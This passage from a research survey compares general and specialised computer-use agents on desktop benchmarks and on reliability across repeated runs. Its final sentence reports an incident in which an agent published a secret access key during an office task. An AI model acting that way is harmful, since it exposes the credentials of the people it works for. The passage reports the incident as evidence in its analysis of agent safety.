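| GPT-5.5 | General | 13.0% | 49.5% | June release | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release | XLANG Lab |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Specialised | 13.9% | 40.0% | Not stated | Alibaba |
| Navigator n2 | Specialised | – | 65.2% | Not stated | Yutori |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 27.3% | 62.7% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
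| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | General | 31.4% | 68.3% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | General | 44.3% | 77.7% | Not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | General | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | – | 72.6% | August release, offline part | OpenAI |
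| Gemini 4 Argon | General | – | 69.2% | August release, offline part | Google |

Claude Opus 5 appears twice because Snorkel AI lists two results for it with the same effort setting and tools. Their full-completion rates differ by 13 points, or about 14 workflows. Opus 5 also has two results at every other effort level, so Snorkel AI probably ran two series of tests, perhaps on different task releases. The 44.3% result is the highest published rate of full completion, but it is not a safe basis for comparing Opus 5 with other models until Snorkel AI labels the entries.

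Steel.dev notes that Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for its test of Fable 5.1, so that score isn't directly comparable with the others either. The best general models probably went from completing a fifth of the workflows in June to between a third and just under half by early December.

### Specialised models on long workflows

Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent completed 13.9% of the workflows in July, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. That is one more workflow than GPT-5.5 completed in XLANG Lab's tests, although Qwen-UI-Agent's partial score was 9.5 points lower. Its training included tasks of over 100 steps, which are still short compared with the workflows in this test.

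The stronger result comes from Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model that the company trained specifically for computer use and released in August. Its partial score of 65.2% was less than a point below Claude Fable 5's. It cost $1.46 per task, compared with the roughly $72 that XLANG Lab paid for Claude Opus 4.8. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that n2 had already reached 62.0% with 300 steps.

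Yutori has not published how often n2 fully completes tasks, and n2's partial score is only a rough guide to that rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slightly lower partial score, completed 27% of tasks, and Muse Spark 1.3, with a slightly higher one, completed 32%. But Simular's agent Sai completed just 28% despite a partial score of 73.0%. If a model often stops just short of finishing, it can have a high partial score even though a person must still find and fix the last mistake in most of its work.

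Long workflows may have been familiar to n2. In the two months before n2's release, after OSWorld 2.0 had come out, Yutori generated over 10,000 training tasks across hundreds of programs. Yutori also cites OSWorld 2.0's findings about how agents choose between clicking and typing commands, and says it trained n2 to make that choice well. Nothing suggests that Yutori trained n2 on the test's tasks.

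Both specialised models can run commands as well as click. The results collected by Snorkel AI, Steel.dev and Yutori include no scores for UI-TARS, OpenCUA or Holo3. There is therefore no evidence on how a model trained mainly to operate the GUI would perform on an hour-long task, though UI-TARS's results on much shorter tasks are not encouraging.

### Other operating systems

OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 both run on Linux desktops, which few office workers use. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test with 48 tasks for each of six platforms (Windows, Linux, macOS, iPhones, Android phones and the web) and 12 tasks that combine a desktop with a phone. People needed an average of 68 actions per task but only about three and a half minutes, so the tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0.

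The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. Results varied widely by platform. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all beat people on Linux, but the best model result was 41.7% on iPhones, 33.5 percentage points below the human score, and 54.2% on macOS, 25.6 points below.

The strong Linux results are consistent with models having practised most on Linux, the platform of the best-known tests. But the controls also differ between platforms. A date that takes one click in a desktop window may require spinning a set of wheels on a phone. Shen and colleagues tested nine general models and no specialised ones, so the results can't show which kind adapts better to an unfamiliar platform.

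### Tasks that users brought themselves

Researchers chose the tasks in most of these tests, but ordinary users chose them in *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each user set up a Windows or Linux computer in the cloud, adding their own files if they wished, and wrote a task. Two unnamed agents then attempted it on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, judged whether each had succeeded and voted for the better one. After removing unsuitable tasks, the researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents, most of them models from 2025.

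They turned the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If two agents have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a vote with probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

| Agent | Kind | Rating | Votes | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Specialised | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
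| Operator (OpenAI) | Specialised | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | Combined system | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Specialised | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | General | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

UI-TARS-1.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, and both UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator beat it on two tests of live websites, but both ranked below it in users' votes. The reversal is modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead of 48 rating points over UI-TARS-1.5 means it should win 57% of the votes between them, and the two were correct about equally often.

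CoAct-1, which can also write code and call tools, came fifth. Wang and colleagues found that agents of this type did very well on scripted tests but often chose the wrong tool or misused tools on users' tasks.

To test whether familiar tasks explained the changes in rank, they divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that didn't. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in both groups. So part of UI-TARS-1.5's strength on OSWorld seems to be specific to tasks of that kind.

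UI-TARS-1.5 still did well on users' tasks, where users judged it correct about half the time, far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Wang and colleagues ran the agents with their developers' own prompts and settings where available, so this result supports the view that the unfamiliar format in RiskWebWorld caused much of the poor performance there. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5 among the proprietary agents, so they probably tested a stronger version than the 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download.

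Voters cared most about whether an agent got the task right. When two agents got about equally far, voters tended to prefer the one that asked them questions or corrected its own mistakes. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 seldom did either.

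## Repeated runs of the same task

In Computer Agent Arena, each agent attempted a user's task once, but someone who gives an agent the same job every week needs results from repeated runs.

Researchers summarise repeated runs of the same task using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a correct result and discard the rest. If nobody checks the work, pass^k is more suitable.

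If an agent makes n runs of a task and c of them succeed, that task contributes:

- to Pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)
- to Pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Averaging over all tasks gives the final figure. Suppose an agent runs three tasks three times each:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, 3 successes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
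| Task B, 2 successes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Task C, 0 successes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass^k (average of the rows above) | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| Pass@k | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Task B's three runs form three possible pairs, and only one pair contains two successes, which gives 1/3. The two measures are equal at k = 1 and diverge as k increases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises many papers for reporting only the figure for k = 1, often from a single run, which hides this difference.

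### Three runs on OSWorld

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents three times each on OSWorld's tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Kind | Pass^1 | Pass^3 | Share of success kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 0.702 | 0.612 | 87% | 0.090 |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | General | 0.576 | 0.454 | 79% | 0.122 |
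| Kimi K2.5 | General | 0.508 | 0.357 | 70% | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | General | 0.329 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.107 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 0.253 | 0.152 | 60% | 0.101 |
| OpenCUA | Specialised | 0.226 | 0.125 | 55% | 0.101 |

The share of success kept is Pass^3 divided by Pass^1, which is the probability that two more runs will both succeed after one success. It is 87% for Claude and 60% for UI-TARS.

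Each agent mostly succeeded on the same tasks each time, so all six succeeded three times in a row on many more tasks than they would have if every task had been equally difficult. In that case, Claude would have succeeded three times in a row on 35% of the tasks (0.702³) and UI-TARS on under 2%.

The two specialised models kept the smallest shares, but this doesn't show that specialised training makes a model less dependable, because stronger models tend to keep a larger share whatever their training. In the extreme case where every task has the same chance p of success, the share is p², which is 49% for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and 6% for one that succeeds 25% of the time.

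The specialised models look better if we count the loss over all tasks. UI-TARS and OpenCUA each lost about 10 points between Pass^1 and Pass^3, close to Claude's 9, while Kimi lost 15. But this measure can make a weak agent look consistent, because tasks it fails in every run add nothing to the loss.

The harnesses also differ. Agent S3 normally includes a specialised clicker, so the GPT-5 and Qwen rows probably describe combined systems.

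*GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu et al., 2026) ran four general models and two versions of OpenCUA three times on 361 OSWorld tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of the tasks received a score of zero in at least one run and a positive score in another.

### Randomness in the model and on the screen

A language model normally picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three models always pick the most probable token. They also removed small calculation differences that arise when a server processes several requests together. In a further test, the model wrote a plan from the task and the first screenshot, then followed that plan in every run. The table gives Pass^3.

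| Model | Kind | Normal | No randomness | No randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |
| OpenCUA | Specialised | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in Agent S3 | General | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |

Removing randomness helped both specialised models and hurt Qwen, and all three changes were statistically significant. It also reversed the three models' order by share of success kept, with UI-TARS at 71%, OpenCUA at 69% and Qwen at 57%. The specialised models' low shares in the first table therefore depend partly on a setting that the testers chose.

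Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from what it expected. Without randomness, an agent may keep repeating a useless action. This could explain Qwen's result, but not why the other two models improved.

The fixed plan restored Qwen's score and made little further difference to OpenCUA. Its effect on UI-TARS is unclear because the published figures conflict. The paper reports a net gain of 14 tasks completed in all three runs, but the rise in Pass^3 corresponds to about six.

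Every agent had a lower Pass^3 than Pass^1 even without randomness in the model, because the computer's state varies between runs. Yang and colleagues reset a desktop twice, one minute apart, and the first screenshots already differed. Clocks move on, notifications appear and web pages load at different speeds. A small early difference can lead an agent to take a different series of actions in each run.

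To measure how much appearance matters, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed the desktop's wallpaper, pointer size, dock position, icon style and time zone. They then combined one ordinary run with a run on each of two altered desktops.

When the desktop was changed, Claude's Pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557, a net loss of about 20 tasks. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which could be due to chance, and Kimi's barely changed. Claude's score may have fallen more than Kimi's because Claude started out more consistent, while Kimi was already inconsistent on an unchanged desktop. The experiment didn't include specialised models, but both general and specialised models had clicked less accurately when a browser was zoomed out.

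### Vague instructions

If an instruction has several reasonable readings and the test's script accepts only one, an agent whose reading varies between runs will pass some runs and fail others without making an obvious mistake.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite OSWorld's instructions to include whatever its evaluation scripts check. One original instruction asked for an entry about the AI researcher Yann LeCun in a table. The new version named the file, the web page to use and the six columns to fill, and success rose from 0% to 100%. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand because 20 made the task impossible and five gave away the answer.

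In another experiment, the agent could retry up to five times after a failure. In one version it learned only that it had failed, while in the other a language model playing the user explained what was wrong. The table gives Pass^3 for each approach.

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 0.454 | 0.576 | 0.557 | 0.632 |
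| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | 0.668 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.496 | 0.634 |

Clearer instructions helped all three models. Kimi's gain in Pass^3 could be due to chance, but the rise in its ordinary success rate, from 0.508 to 0.555, was statistically significant. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction was at least as dependable as up to six attempts with a vague one.

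Some of these gains come from repairing the test. In one task, the original instruction was to find the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checking script accepted exactly three, so every agent that followed the instruction failed. The rewritten instruction is to find three.

The simulated user's explanations were also better than most users could give. Claude was told to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" and switched off dimming, but the script was checking a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before counting as inactive. The simulated user then gave Claude that setting's technical name and the required value.

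Other cases were ambiguous. GPT-5 made Times New Roman the default font for the open document, but the script required it for all documents. Kimi added a "note" to a slide as a comment instead of a speaker note. A person could have clarified either instruction in a sentence if the agent had asked.

In the retry results, a run counts as a success if any of its attempts succeeds, so the figures partly measure Pass@k. The retries also depend on someone noticing each failure and telling the agent.

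### Learning from earlier runs

An agent with a clear instruction can still fail if it picks a fragile way to do the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent becomes more dependable when it learns from its earlier runs. Starting from the clearer instructions, they ran each task three times. A language model compared the successful and failed runs, then wrote down what to do, what to avoid and a step-by-step plan. The agent received this advice for three more runs. The language model then revised the advice, and the agent ran the task again.

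GPT-5's Pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.618 with the first advice and to 0.651 with the second. Kimi's rose from 0.382 to 0.435, then fell to 0.424. Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.632, then recovered to 0.662. The researchers suspect that Claude's preference for code caused the initial drop. Code can change a file without changing the screen, so the language model had an incomplete account of what Claude had done.

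The advice covered the same tasks that the agent then repeated, and its writer knew for certain which runs had succeeded. A company that runs the same job every week could use this method if it checked the first few results carefully. The experiment doesn't show that the advice would help with a new job.

Yang and colleagues looked for lessons that apply to new tasks. Their system compares repeated runs, groups failures that recur across tasks and edits the harness to prevent them. For example, it might make the agent deal with an open save window before it reports success. The system keeps an edit only if the average score doesn't fall and the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

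On 201 tasks that the system had not used, the edits raised the four general models' average scores by 5.5 to 10.2 points. OpenCUA-32B gained 1.5 points and OpenCUA-72B gained 2.9. Specialised models may be less able to use a changed harness, as BU-30B's trouble with a shorter prompt suggests. But OpenCUA started from its own harness, while the general models started from Agent S3, which may have had more room for improvement.

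### Choosing the best of ten runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%, which is the share a user can depend on.

Its total score still varied little between runs. In Yutori's copy of the official results, it averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

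If an agent can do a task but often doesn't, running it several times and choosing the best result should help. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, tested this with ten runs on identical copies of the computer:

1. For each action, a language model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For clicks, it also gets a marker at the click position and an enlarged view of the area.
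2. These notes become a short account of each run.
3. A judging model reads all ten accounts together and picks one run.

Comparing several runs side by side and choosing the best one raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%. This was about half of the possible gain, since at least one run succeeded on only 78% of tasks. With the weaker GPT-5 mini, the same method raised the rate from 49.8% to 60.2%, while judging each run separately raised it only to 50.4%.

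The choice of run mattered on 159 tasks, where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. On 78.4% of these tasks, the judge picked a run that the test's script accepted. People reviewed the remaining cases and decided that most of the chosen runs were correct, which raised the figure to 92.8%. In eight of the 12 real errors, the notes were wrong, for example because the model had overlooked a minus sign.

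The improvement is expensive. One attempt cost about $0.72 and took 15 minutes on average, so ten attempts cost about $7.20, excluding the cost of judging. The nine extra attempts add $6.48 per task and produce 7.3 more successes per hundred tasks, so each extra success costs about $89.

The method also requires tasks that the agent can safely do ten times. Using a separate copy of the computer for each run keeps the runs separate but doesn't protect anything online, so ten attempts to send an invoice could send ten invoices. Even where repeating a task is safe, the method is a partial remedy, because a higher average doesn't show whether the judge would pick a correct result every time.

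### Results from newer models

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks they had chosen to represent the whole test. The model succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks and in none on the other six.

Astra's Pass^1 was 0.872 and its Pass^3 was 0.856. Its Pass^3 was therefore 98% of its Pass^1, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison is imprecise because it rests on fifty tasks in a different harness, but very few of Astra's results were due to luck. Choosing the best of five runs would have helped on at most two tasks, and Astra already completed those in four of the five runs.

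Astra's own limits may not explain all six of its constant failures. *PreAct* (2026) describes four tasks that failed in all five runs with both Claude and Gemini, and traces the failures to problems in the harness and the interface, such as a drawing area missing from the text outline of the screen. Repeating a run can't show whether a failure comes from a problem like this or from a limit of the model.

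How quickly the harness returns screenshots can also affect reliability. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the test with a harness that returned a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action instead of the usual two to three seconds. After Astra opened a "Save As" window, the first screenshot was taken too early to show it. The number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five, though this increase could be due to chance.

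Results on harder tasks still vary widely between runs. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test of professional desktop work, found that Kimi K2.6 completed 28.7% of a sample of tasks in one run and 45.6% at least once in six runs. In an expenses task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. This is a single example, selected to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such swings occur.

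There is much less evidence for recent specialised models. For Holo3, the official results give only the average of two runs, which doesn't show how many tasks had different outcomes between them. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Yutori's Navigator n2 on the same 50 tasks at four reasoning settings. It scored between 67.6% and 79.6%, with the lowest score at medium effort. More reasoning should not lower the score and then raise it, so some of this spread is probably variation between runs. The general model GPT-5.6 Luna had a similar dip at medium effort in one of its two harnesses, so there is no sign that the problem is specific to n2.

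### A wider definition of reliability

An agent that repeats its successes can still be unreliable in other ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power to propose 12 measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost.
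- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results when it does.

Their measure of consistent results is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The three tasks in the worked example score 1, 1/9 and 1, an average of 0.70, although their Pass^3 is 0.333. An agent that failed every run would get a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside a success rate. For Astra's 50 tasks, the measure is 0.97.

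Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 general models on research and customer service tasks. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These agents worked mainly through software tools, so the findings may not apply to agents that operate a screen.

The overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all the measures separate and recommends setting a minimum result for each before testing starts. That seems wise for computer-use agents too, since an agent with a high average score can still pay the wrong person.

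Researchers have compared general and specialised models on only some of these measures. Both the reliability study and Yang and colleagues measured how consistent results were for both kinds. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) also examines how steadily agents work within a run, and two of its eleven models are specialised.

Evidence on robustness has more gaps. Tests with altered web pages included both kinds of model but measured only single clicks, while the test with altered desktops measured whole tasks but included only general models. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) comes closer to everyday use by testing four specialised models and two general Qwen models on the same kinds of task in phone apps that contain different users' data.

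OSWorld doesn't collect confidence estimates from agents, so its scores can't show whether general or specialised models can predict when they are likely to fail. The safety evidence from long office tasks is mostly individual incidents, such as one in which an agent published a secret access key.
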